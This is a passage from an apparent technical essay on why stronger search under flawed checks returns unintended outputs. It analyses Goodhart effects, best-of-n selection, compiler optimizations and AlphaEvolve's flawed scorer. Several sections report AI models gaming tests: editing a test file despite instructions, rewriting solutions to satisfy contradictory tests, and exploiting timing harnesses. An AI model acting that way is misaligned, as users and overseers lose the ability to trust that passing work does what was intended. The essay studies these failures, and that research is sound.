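where β > 0 sets the price of moving away from γ, and the KL divergence now uses natural logarithms. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to q(x), and set the result to zero:

C(x) − β(log(q(x)/γ(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

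Solving for q(x) gives

q(x) ∝ γ(x) · exp(C(x)/β).

Every passing output gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every failing output gets the factor 1. The unintended share is therefore

b·e^(1/β) / (a·e^(1/β) + b·e^(1/β)) = b/(a + b),

for every value of β. Making the optimizer care more about passing moves probability from failures to passing outputs in general, and merge sort stays 23 times as likely as the empty-list routine.

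Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out how β relates to the pass rate. To reach a pass rate of μ, the optimizer needs

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p).

In the sorting example, a 90% pass rate requires β ≈ 0.30 and a 99% pass rate requires β ≈ 0.18. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is γ restricted to the outputs that pass. Of all distributions whose outputs always pass, it has the smallest KL divergence from γ. Sampling from γ until an output passes produces this same distribution. With a limit of 4 draws, sampling gives the same distribution as the optimizer with β ≈ 0.535.

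The result does not hold at β = 0, where the objective gives the highest score to every distribution that always passes, including one that always returns the empty list. A real model may also be unable to represent the ideal optimum. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences that pass when the first token equals the last, and a model that sees only the previous token. For small β, the model puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine passing sequences. After a collapse like that, the unintended share is near 0% or near 100%, depending on which output the model favors. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the target distribution itself, which can lack diversity even if the optimizer matches it exactly. The invariance preserves γ's odds, including any imbalance in them.

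### What can change the odds

So the third premise is false on a single task, both for pure resampling and for the exact optimum of the penalized objective. Three things can change the odds.

A secondary objective such as speed directly shifts the odds toward unintended solutions. This effect grows with the number of passing outputs, because a larger pool is more likely to contain the empty-list routine.

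A change in the mix of solved tasks, like the one Stroebl and colleagues found, can raise the overall share of unintended solutions even if the share on each task stays the same.

The generator can also change, which gives a and b new values. Three of the five kinds of stronger search work this way. A larger output space can raise or lower the unintended share, as with the larger grammars in program synthesis. Training on verdicts changes the generator's probabilities, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition under which the unintended share grows during this training. Reasoning about the check changes the probabilities from one prompt to the next, without training.

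### A generator that reasons about the check

Suppose reasoning multiplies a by A and b by B. This multiplies the odds of an unintended output, b/a, by B/A, so the share of unintended outputs rises exactly when reasoning helps the generator find unintended outputs more than intended ones.

In a task with a = 0.3 and b = 0.000006, about 1 in 50,000 returned outputs is unintended. If having the generator study the specification before it answers doubles a to 0.6 and multiplies b by 1,000 to 0.006, the unintended share becomes 0.006/0.606, or about 1 in 100. The odds of an unintended output have risen 500-fold, although about 99 in 100 returned outputs are still intended.

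The user sees an improvement, because the pass rate has risen from 30% to 61%. KL divergence barely changes. If the relative odds within each group stay the same, the distribution of returned outputs is 1.74 bits from the original γ without reasoning and 1.81 bits with it. But the density ratio for the unintended outputs rises from 3.3 to 1,650.

The same factors have a much larger effect on a harder task. If a starts at 0.0024 and b at 0.0001, 4% of returned outputs are unintended. Reasoning raises a to 0.0048 and b to 0.1, which brings the unintended share to 95%.

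In the reverse case, reasoning multiplies a by 1,000 and b by 2. A generator that rarely manages to write a difficult algorithm, and about as rarely finds a loophole, might have a = b = 0.0005, so half of its passing outputs are unintended. A better generator that can write the algorithm might have a = 0.5 and b = 0.001. It finds loopholes twice as often, but only 0.2% of its passing outputs are unintended.

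The Bayes formula above does not show this choice, but its ε depends on which wrong outputs the generator writes as well as on the check. If the check alone determined ε, a more capable generator would always have a lower unintended share, because a higher α means fewer wrong outputs for the check to accept. But against the same specification, a generator that writes its wrong outputs to fit the check will have a much higher ε than one that makes careless mistakes, most of which the check rejects.

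There is evidence for both cases. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had higher false positive rates than stronger ones, and the pattern held across the Command, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models. The problems were short and the stronger models could solve most of them, conditions that favor the reverse case.

Evidence for the harmful case comes mostly from tasks in which the tests contradict the written instructions. No output can both pass and follow the instructions, so a = 0 and every pass is unintended. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), GPT-5 passed 54.0% of the time on one such set, built from a benchmark of real software repositories, and more capable models generally had higher pass rates. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so capability alone doesn't determine whether the rate rises or falls.

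*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran a similar test with 120 episodes per model and told every model not to modify the test file. GPT-5.6 obeyed, but in 86% of episodes it rewrote its solution to satisfy the bad test, sometimes by dropping a rule that the specification required. Qwen edited the test file in 18 episodes. Blocking changes to the test file would have stopped Qwen's edits but not GPT-5.6's rewrites. Given 200 written dilemmas, GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut, so asking a model what it would do is a poor way to estimate b.

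A model that gives an unintended solution to a formal specification may not be disobeying any instruction. Bursuc and colleagues noticed that models gave trivial solutions to weak Dafny specifications, and they describe this as correct behavior, since a weak specification is still a valid task, though not the one its author intended. A generator that interprets such a specification accurately and has no other description of the goal will raise b.

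However, the rates on impossible tasks probably overstate b on ordinary ones. A model that can see how to write the sort has little reason to look for the empty list, but impossible tasks are designed to have no intended solution. Measuring B/A would require running the same model with and without reasoning on solvable tasks with known gaps in their specifications, and counting the intended and unintended outputs that pass.

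## Choosing the best output among those that pass, and extremal Goodhart effects

A developer with twenty verified sorting routines needs only one and will probably keep the fastest, which makes speed a secondary objective. The unintended share stays at b/p if the search returns the first draft that passes, no matter how many drafts it may use, but the share can rise almost to 100% if the search keeps the best from a growing pool of passing drafts.

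People usually explain such failures by *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become a poor guide once someone optimizes for it. The relevant version here is the *extremal Goodhart effect*, in which a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not at the proxy's extreme values. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models selection with a threshold c. The optimizer allows any state whose proxy value is at least c, and selects harder by raising c. It is unclear at first how this could apply to a formal check, because a check has only two values, so the optimizer cannot raise c any further once it requires a pass.

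Extremal Goodhart effects can arise under a pass/fail check in two ways. First, a pass can itself be an extreme value. If one draft in a billion passes, requiring a pass is about as selective as choosing the best of a billion drafts (30 bits of selection), and whatever passes may have little in common with the ordinary programs on which the author learned to trust the check. The damage then depends on the sizes of a and b on that task, since the search still doesn't rank passing outputs against each other. Second, a secondary objective such as speed adds the scale that a pass/fail check lacks, so the search can select for faster outputs among those that pass.

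### Keeping the fastest draft

Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.000001, so γ produces 100,000 intended solutions for every unintended output. Suppose also that every unintended output is faster than every intended solution, as a routine that returns the empty list would be. If best-of-n ranks the passing drafts by speed, it returns an unintended output whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability

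1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

The table compares this with returning the first draft that passes. Both columns give the probability that the user receives an unintended output.

| Drafts allowed (n) | First draft that passes | Fastest draft that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 99.995% |

The formula for the fastest draft doesn't contain *a*, so a generator that wrote intended solutions 90% of the time instead of 10% would get the same results in that column unless its *b* were also lower.

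With b = 0.000001, an unintended output becomes more likely than not at around 693,000 drafts. Most people would not ask a language model for that many, but this value of b is optimistic. With b = 0.016, the illustrative figure used earlier for program repair, 43 drafts are enough.

Some systems also examine far more candidates than they request from a model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs that search for mathematical objects. A single call to the model can produce a program that tries millions of candidates. The search also builds on its best results so far, so it can reach a high score with fewer candidates than independent draws would need.

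### When the best intended solutions score higher

The example makes the strong assumption that unintended outputs are always faster than every intended one. The pool contains about 100,000 intended solutions for each unintended output, so an unintended output must beat the fastest of about 100,000 to be selected. If both groups had the same distribution of speeds, keeping the fastest would amount to picking a passing draft at random, and the unintended share would stay at b/p. A secondary objective can also favor intended solutions, as Prophet's ranking of patches by their resemblance to human ones did for several defects.

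More generally, let A(s) be the probability under γ of an intended solution that scores above s, and B(s) that of an unintended output that scores above s. If a search accepts only passing outputs that score above s, the unintended share is

B(s) / (A(s) + B(s)).

With no minimum score, this is b/p. As the minimum score s rises, the result depends on which group has more probability remaining at the highest scores, which may not be the group with more probability at lower scores.

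For example, keep a and b as before, but let one intended solution in a million be exceptional and faster than every unintended output. Under γ, an exceptional solution then has probability d = 0.0000001, a tenth of b. Best-of-n returns an unintended output only if the pool contains at least one of those and no exceptional solution, which has probability

(1 − d)ⁿ − (1 − d − b)ⁿ.

| Drafts (n) | No exceptional solutions | With exceptional solutions |
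|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 57% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 37% |
| 100,000,000 | 100% | 0.005% |

With exceptional solutions, the probability peaks at about 72%, near 2.4 million drafts, and then falls toward zero. A developer who tested this system only up to a million drafts would conclude that more search is dangerous, but that conclusion would be wrong at a hundred million drafts.

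Whether real intended solutions have such a long upper tail depends on what the loophole saves. If the specification lets a program do no work at all, no intended solution can be faster. If it only lets a program skip one validation step, the saving is small and fixed, and a better algorithm can save much more. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrote 189 small Lean functions for speed and had to prove each rewrite equivalent to the original. The median speedup was only 1.117×, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast, and the largest speedup was 128,292×, from replacing a repeated sum with a closed formula. These speedups come from different functions, not from repeated drafts of one function, so they show only that legitimate speedups can be very large.

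### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and they call for different remedies. Garrabrant proposed four categories, which Manheim and Garrabrant then defined more carefully.

A *regressional* effect occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for its errors. If a program's measured speed is its true speed plus noise, noise probably made the program with the best measurement look faster than it is. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study that timed 500 pairs of identical programs. One program in each pair appeared faster, by 1.12× on average and by 1.91× in the top 5% of pairs. A developer who keeps the best of many measurements will therefore overestimate the winner's speed. But this noise is unrelated to whether the program sorts, so the regressional effect by itself gives no reason to expect more unintended outputs.

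An *extremal* effect occurs when selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplification that is accurate enough for ordinary cases, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself differs past some boundary. In their simple model of this, the goal equals M + x when the proxy M is at or below a threshold, and M + y when M is above it.

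The sorting example changes regime at the speed of the fastest possible sort. Among programs that really sort, a faster one is better, but any passing program that exceeds that speed must have skipped some of the work. Ordinary drafts don't reveal this because almost none of them are that fast.

A *causal* effect requires acting on the system, not just choosing from it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching them anything. The equivalent here is tampering with the timer or rewriting the postcondition. Choosing among finished drafts can't do this, because it doesn't change a draft's speed or behavior. Assuming a sound check and a fixed specification rules out changes to the specification, but not tampering with the timer. Ye and colleagues list earlier cases in which optimizers exploited bugs in the test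 harness or weaknesses in how it measured time.

In an *adversarial* effect, another agent with its own goals exploits the selector's choice of proxy. If a contractor knows that the client will keep the fastest program that passes, the contractor can submit one built to win on speed alone. Loopholes then no longer turn up only by accident, so their probability b is no longer small. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the person who sets a measure creates the conflict by rewarding an agent for meeting it. Training a generator on a check's verdicts is similar, although the generator needn't have had any goals beforehand.

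So the best-of-n example is extremal. It needs no adversary and no tampering, and accurate timing would make it slightly worse.

### Light and heavy tails

Several mathematical results appear to give conditions under which strong selection on a flawed proxy is safe. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. They study how the average of V among cases with U above a threshold t changes as t grows.

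The answer depends on the upper tail of the error X. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed. An extreme value of either is very improbable, so their sum U is most likely to reach 10 when each contributes about 5. Selecting for higher U therefore keeps raising V. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, an extremely high U most likely comes from one very large error, with little contribution from V.

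Kwa and colleagues prove both cases under slightly stronger conditions when V and the error X are independent. If X has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average of V returns to its value without selection. If X's tail falls off faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

It would be easy to conclude that a secondary objective with light-tailed errors is safe. The sorting example shows why this is wrong. Give each intended solution V = 1 and each unintended output V = 0, let the score be V + X, and let T(x) be the probability that the error exceeds x. If the error is independent of V, the unintended share among passing outputs that score above s is

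b·T(s) / (a·T(s − 1) + b·T(s)).

An intended solution needs an error of only s − 1 to reach the threshold, while an unintended output needs s. T(s) is never larger than T(s − 1), so the share of unintended outputs never exceeds b/p. As s rises, this share falls to zero for normally distributed errors and returns to b/p for heavy-tailed errors of the kind in the theorem. So if the error is independent, selecting harder never produces a larger share of unintended outputs than drawing until something passes, whatever the tail.

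The rise to 99.995% must therefore come from dependence between true value and error. The empty-list routine has a low true value because it doesn't sort, and a high error because not sorting makes it fast. Even if its speed advantage is limited, so that the error is bounded and has the lightest possible tail, the share still approaches 100%. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

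A later formalization drops the assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal and define four outcomes as selection on the proxy becomes extreme:

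- No Goodhart: the proxy stays positively correlated with the goal among the selected cases, and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation disappears, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average goal approaches its minimum.

They work out two cases. In the first, the goal G and the error ξ are jointly normal with mean zero, and the proxy is M = G + ξ. Among cases with M above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

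m · (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the numerator positive. The average goal then grows without limit even though its correlation with the proxy fades, so the outcome is benign. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This conclusion depends on the variance assumption. If Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and Cov(G, ξ) = −1.5, then Var(M) = 2 and the average goal is about −m/4, so selecting harder on the proxy steadily lowers the goal even though both tails are still light. The negative covariance matters for fast programs because doing the work takes time.

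In their second case, the goal g is never negative, and the probability that the error exceeds a large x falls exponentially in g, so nearly all of the largest errors occur when g is close to zero. Selecting on the proxy favors those cases and drives the average goal to its minimum, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the goal fell faster when the error had a lighter tail, the reverse of what the results for independent errors suggest. This is one constructed example, but it shows that a developer who knows only the tail of the error can't determine how hard it is safe to select.

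### Edge instantiation and unforeseen maxima

Yudkowsky described the same difficulty in two entries on the website Arbital in the mid-2010s, before the four categories existed. An *unforeseen maximum* occurs when someone writes an objective with one kind of solution in mind, but a different kind scores higher. In his example, designers tell an AI to produce smiles and expect it to make people happy, but covering everything in tiny molecular smiley faces would produce far more smiles. *Edge instantiation* is the claim that this should happen often, because the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the space of possibilities, where it looks strange to the person who wrote the objective.

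Yudkowsky also expected the problem to be hard to patch, since ruling out one strange maximum tends to expose another. In the sorting task, for example, the fastest program that passes does about as little as the specification allows. If the output only has to be in ascending order, that program returns the empty list. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program can pass by returning only zeros. If every element of the output must also occur in the input, a program can repeat the first element, turning [5, 3, 2] into [5, 5, 5].

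The patching ends in the sorting example because, once the specification includes the permutation clause, the fastest program that passes is a real sort. Yudkowsky was concerned with goals such as human happiness, for which nobody knows how to write a complete specification. Patching ends only if the author can write one, and until then each patch removes only the loopholes that someone has noticed.

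### Compilers that delete safety checks

C compilers have been choosing fast outputs under an incomplete specification for decades. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and the C standard defines which translations are acceptable. For certain operations, such as overflowing a signed integer or reading through a null pointer, the standard imposes no requirements, which programmers call *undefined behavior*. If an execution would contain such an operation, any translation of that execution conforms to the standard, so the compiler may choose whichever makes the rest of the program fastest.

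Consider a program that receives a buffer and a length, and wants to reject a length so large that the address wraps around to a small number:

`if (buf + len < buf) return;`

The length is unsigned, so it can't be negative. Moving a pointer more than one position past the last element of its buffer is undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens. Then buf + len is never less than buf, the condition is always false, and the compiler can delete the whole line. The translation conforms to the standard and runs slightly faster, but it no longer protects against the attack the programmer had in mind.

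In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) tested how often this happens by writing six short checks of this kind and giving them to 12 C and C++ compilers, including several versions of gcc and clang. The oldest gcc, version 2.95.3 from 2001, deleted one check, while version 4.8.1 from 2013 deleted five. Clang went from deleting one in version 1.0 to three in version 3.3. The researchers attribute part of the change in gcc to a new analysis that computes the range of values a variable can take.

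Compilers also tended to delete more checks at higher optimization levels, though the pattern was less regular. These levels usually run from -O0, the lowest, to -O3. Most of the deletions began at -O2, the usual setting for software releases, including all five by gcc 4.8.1. Some compilers deleted checks even at -O0, so the researchers warn that lowering the level is not a reliable defense.

They also built a tool, Stack, that looks for code which a compiler can remove only by assuming that undefined behavior never occurs. They used it to find 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. It also flagged code in about 40% of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ in a release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Some compiler could delete each flagged line, but current compilers don't necessarily do so.

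Successive versions of gcc provide good evidence for the third premise, that stronger search returns unintended outputs more often. The rules for these operations stayed largely the same while the optimizer improved, and it began removing checks that had worked for years. A compiler applies rules that its designers expect to save time, rather than generating thousands of translations and timing them, so this isn't a pure case of selection. But newer versions have more rules and better analysis, so they also search a larger space. Compiler designers could fairly object that the standard deliberately allows these translations and that the programmer's check was wrong from the start, but the programmer still wanted the check to run, and a weaker compiler ran it.

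### Flaws in a numerical scorer

AlphaEvolve optimizes a graded score directly. It keeps a population of programs and asks a language model to modify some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, then scores the results, and the next round starts from the higher-scoring programs. Georgiev and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems and described one flawed evaluator in detail.

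The problem is to find the smallest possible density of triangles in a graph (a set of points with edges joining some of them) that has a given density of edges. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve that gives the minimum triangle density for each edge density. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graph-like objects, plotted each as a point, and joined neighboring points with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, and smaller areas were better.

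AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the one under the optimal curve, which should have been impossible. Parts of the curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on the curve can pass below it. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. Each point was a valid construction, but the lines between them passed through triangle densities that no graph can have.

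The researchers fixed the scorer using two known facts. The minimum triangle density never falls as the edge density rises, and its slope never exceeds 3. From each point, they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then scored the area below all of these lines. That area always includes everything under the true curve, so no arrangement of points can score better than the true curve. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

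This is an extremal Goodhart effect of the model-insufficiency kind. Straight lines approximate the curve well when the points are close together and evenly spaced, but badly for the arrangement that benefits most from the approximation error. Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because they knew the best possible score. On an open problem, a score produced by the same flaw could have looked like a new record until somebody examined the construction.

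"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" reports a general "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup. One cause it mentions is a scorer that checks a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, at only finitely many points. A function can be positive at every point the scorer checks and still be negative between them.

For other problems, the researchers guarded against such tricks in advance. One problem was to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. A search could exploit small numerical errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the researchers required the contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. AlphaEvolve then found an arrangement correct to within a tiny numerical error. Across the 67 problems, it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.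 So a strong optimizer with a graded score doesn't inevitably find a loophole, at least when experts design the scorer and repair it after looking at the results.

### Optimizing programs with a proof of equivalence

Ye and colleagues make speed the explicit objective and try to close the gap in the specification. Their task gives the agent a working function f and asks for the fastest replacement f′ it can find, together with a Lean proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. The original function serves as the specification, so a replacement that always returns the empty list can't pass unless the original always returns it too.

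The agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, found faster replacements for 156 of the 189 functions and proved them correct. One function computed the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence by trying both taking and skipping each element, which can require exponentially many steps. The replacement fills in a table and ran more than 4,000 times faster on the researchers' inputs. The agent had to prove that every entry in the table agrees with the original recursion, which rules out shortcuts that return different results.

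For comparison, Ye and colleagues cite cases in which a faster program only had to pass tests to be accepted. In one, an apparent sixfold speedup came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them. In another, an audit found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that an optimization system had accepted. Weak checks let these failures through when programs were optimized for speed, and a proof over all inputs would exclude those that change a program's results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proof, because the programs and optimizers differ.

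With a complete specification, b is zero for the returned values, and selection cannot raise it. The speed measurement can still mislead. An agent that knows the timing inputs could make the program fast on those inputs and slow on others, so Ye and colleagues withheld them. The gains were also smaller for whole programs than for individual functions. In 17 applications that the researchers had translated into Lean, the 92 rewritten functions ran 1.864× faster on average, but the applications as a whole gained only 1.120× because much of their running time was spent in other code. A user who selected on the speed of individual functions would get a smaller overall speedup than expected, but the program would still compute what was specified.

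Equivalence is also a limited specification because it preserves any bugs in the original, requires an original to exist, and can be stricter than users need. For example, reordering a sum of floating-point numbers can save time but changes the rounding, and many callers wouldn't mind a small difference. Ye and colleagues discuss replacing equality with a weaker relation, such as a bound on the relative error, but warn that a loose relation could let a rewrite drop behavior that callers rely on. That would make b positive again while the optimizer is already selecting for speed. One possible response is to limit how far up the speed ranking the search can reach, as quantilization does.

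## Tasks where the intended solution is harder to find than the unintended one

If a search returns the first passing draft, a larger budget doesn't change the probability that a passing output on a given task is unintended. But developers usually run a search on many tasks, and the budget affects which of them end with a passing output. A small budget yields passing outputs mostly on easy tasks, and a larger one adds more on harder tasks. If loopholes account for a larger share of the passing outputs on those harder tasks, the overall unintended share rises, even though nobody ranks the passing outputs.

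### How a larger budget changes the mix

Suppose a developer has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Let a be the probability that a draft passes with the intended solution, and b the probability that it passes with an unintended one. On each easy task, a = 0.2 and b = 0.0002, so about 1 in 1,000 passing drafts has an unintended solution. On each hard task, a = 0.000001 and b = 0.0001, so about 99% of passing drafts have unintended solutions, but only about 1 in 10,000 drafts passes.

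| Draws allowed per task | Easy tasks with a passing output | Hard tasks with a passing output | Overall unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.1% | 0.21% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 64% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 49.6% |

With 1,000 tasks of each kind and one draw per task, the developer gets about 200 passing outputs, and probably none is unintended. With 100,000 draws per task, almost all 2,000 tasks end with a passing output. About 991 of these outputs are unintended, and only one of those comes from the easy tasks.

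In general, let rᵢ = bᵢ/pᵢ be the unintended share on task i, and let Sᵢ(n) = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ be the probability that something passes within n draws. The overall share is

Σᵢ rᵢSᵢ(n) / Σᵢ Sᵢ(n).

The budget n affects only the weights Sᵢ(n). With one draw, each task's weight is its pass rate, so easy tasks count the most. As n grows, every weight approaches 1, and the overall share approaches the plain average of the rᵢ.

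Additional passing outputs raise the overall share of unintended ones whenever their ratio of intended to unintended is lower than the ratio among the existing passing outputs. With one draw per task, the existing ratio is 667 to 1, so hard tasks with a ratio of 99 to 1 would raise the unintended share even though 99% of their passing outputs would be intended.

The overall share can also fall if the hard tasks have complete specifications, so that b = 0. With a = 0.0001, the share drops from 0.1% with one draw to 0.05% with 100,000, because all the added successes are intended.

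In the original mix, the draw on which an output passes is evidence about what kind of task it came from. An output that passes on the first draw is unintended 0.15% of the time, while one that passes on the 50th draw is unintended 96% of the time, because by then the search has solved nearly every easy task. Stopping after 20 draws would solve 99% of the easy tasks and keep the overall share of unintended outputs among those that pass at 0.3%. A real developer doesn't know a and b, but could record the number of failures before each success and review the late successes more carefully.

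### When no intended solution is within reach

If the search cannot find the intended solution (a = 0), the unintended share b/(a + b) is 100% for any positive b. A stronger search can then only raise the chance that the developer receives a loophole instead of nothing. Long and Rinard's repair tools had a = 0 for 45 of their 69 defects.

The search risks returning a loophole when the generator can't reach the author's goal and the formal specification is consistent but weaker than that goal. If the specification contradicts itself, no output satisfies it, so b is also zero and the search returns nothing.

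Open problems in mathematics can fit that description. A generator has almost no chance of proving a famous conjecture, so a is close to zero. But if the formal statement omits a condition, the resulting statement may have a short proof.

### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and one of them, now numbered 124, appeared in versions of very different difficulty. Take whole numbers d₁ < … < dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

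1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

Erdős asked this in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, where he required that the numbers have no common factor and that the sum use only powers from dᵏ upward, for any chosen k ≥ 1, which rules out d⁰ = 1. In two problem collections from 1997, he left out the condition on common factors, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow d⁰.

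If 1 is allowed, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. List all the available powers in ascending order. If each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive integer is a sum of entries from the list. Let x be the next power on the list, and let dᵐ be the smallest power of d that hasn't yet appeared. The earlier powers of d add up to

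1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1),

because dᵐ is at least x. Adding this up over all the numbers d₁ to dᵣ gives at least x − 1, by the condition that the fractions sum to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

If 1 is not allowed, the list starts at 3 or higher and the argument fails at its first step. But without the condition on common factors, the answer to that version is no. The numbers 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the inequality, but all their powers from the first upward are even, so no sum of them is odd. The 1997 wording therefore has a short answer whether or not 1 is allowed.

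In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, on the version that allows 1. Within hours it had found a proof and formalized it in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread that Anh Nguyễn opened on the Lean users' chat server, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited.

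Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed in Nguyễn's thread that the proof was correct and that it answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. He added that this was the easier version, about as hard as a competition problem, and that the proof appeared irrelevant to the harder version. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and misstated it, but he called this pure speculation. He found it strange that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy solution, which he took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

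Whether the proof counts as an unintended output therefore depends on what Erdős meant. If he meant the easier question, Aristotle found an intended solution. If he meant the harder one, a was close to zero, and the search returned a valid proof that didn't help answer it. The almost 30 years that the statement had been open may overstate the search's power, because Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it in that time, and he hadn't tried it himself before adding it to the website.

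Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, also had a faulty statement, but people corrected it before it was solved. Terence Tao wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that a version in the intended spirit had existed for only a few months. In another post, Tao wrote that the original wording admitted some unwanted "trivial" solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price found a solution with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 and used Aristotle to check the proof.

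### From single cases to a rate

Two cases don't show how often a prover exploits a misstatement, because nobody knows how many statements people tried or how many of those were flawed. Tao has said of AI results in mathematics generally that "successes are announced and failures are not." Joseph Myers, another participant in the Lean discussion, proposed running a system on every statement in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public library of open problems written in Lean, and reporting the successes, the failures and the statements that turn out to be wrong.

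A Google DeepMind team came close to this in 2026 when it ran an agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems from the library and resolved nine, which covered seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, consider four of the seven unambiguously solved. In two others, the agent resolved only some parts or a variant, and the main problem is still open. The seventh, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The agent settled it for two definitions and left it open for a third.

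The library deliberately lists variants and separate parts of problems, so these partial results aren't loopholes. But they do show that when a collection contains several versions of a hard problem, a prover tends to solve the easier ones, so the count of solved statements overstates how many problems it has solved.

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to prevent this in their own benchmark of 68 conjectures. Where a problem had several readings, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Fifty statements came from Formal Conjectures. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. A system could succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture still had an intended solution.

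Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with much larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom treat the five as real solutions to the intended problems, not as consequences of faulty wording. One disproves a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if all their subsets must have different sums.

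If none of the 68 statements had a loophole that Astra could find, the rate of such loopholes among similar statements is unlikely to exceed about 4%. Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of their program specifications too weak. Bloom's conjectures aren't a random sample, and few specifications have such a well-qualified reviewer. Still, the result suggests that a strong search on very hard tasks need not return loopholes if an expert has checked the statements, because the checking lowers b.

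### Coding tasks whose tests contradict the description

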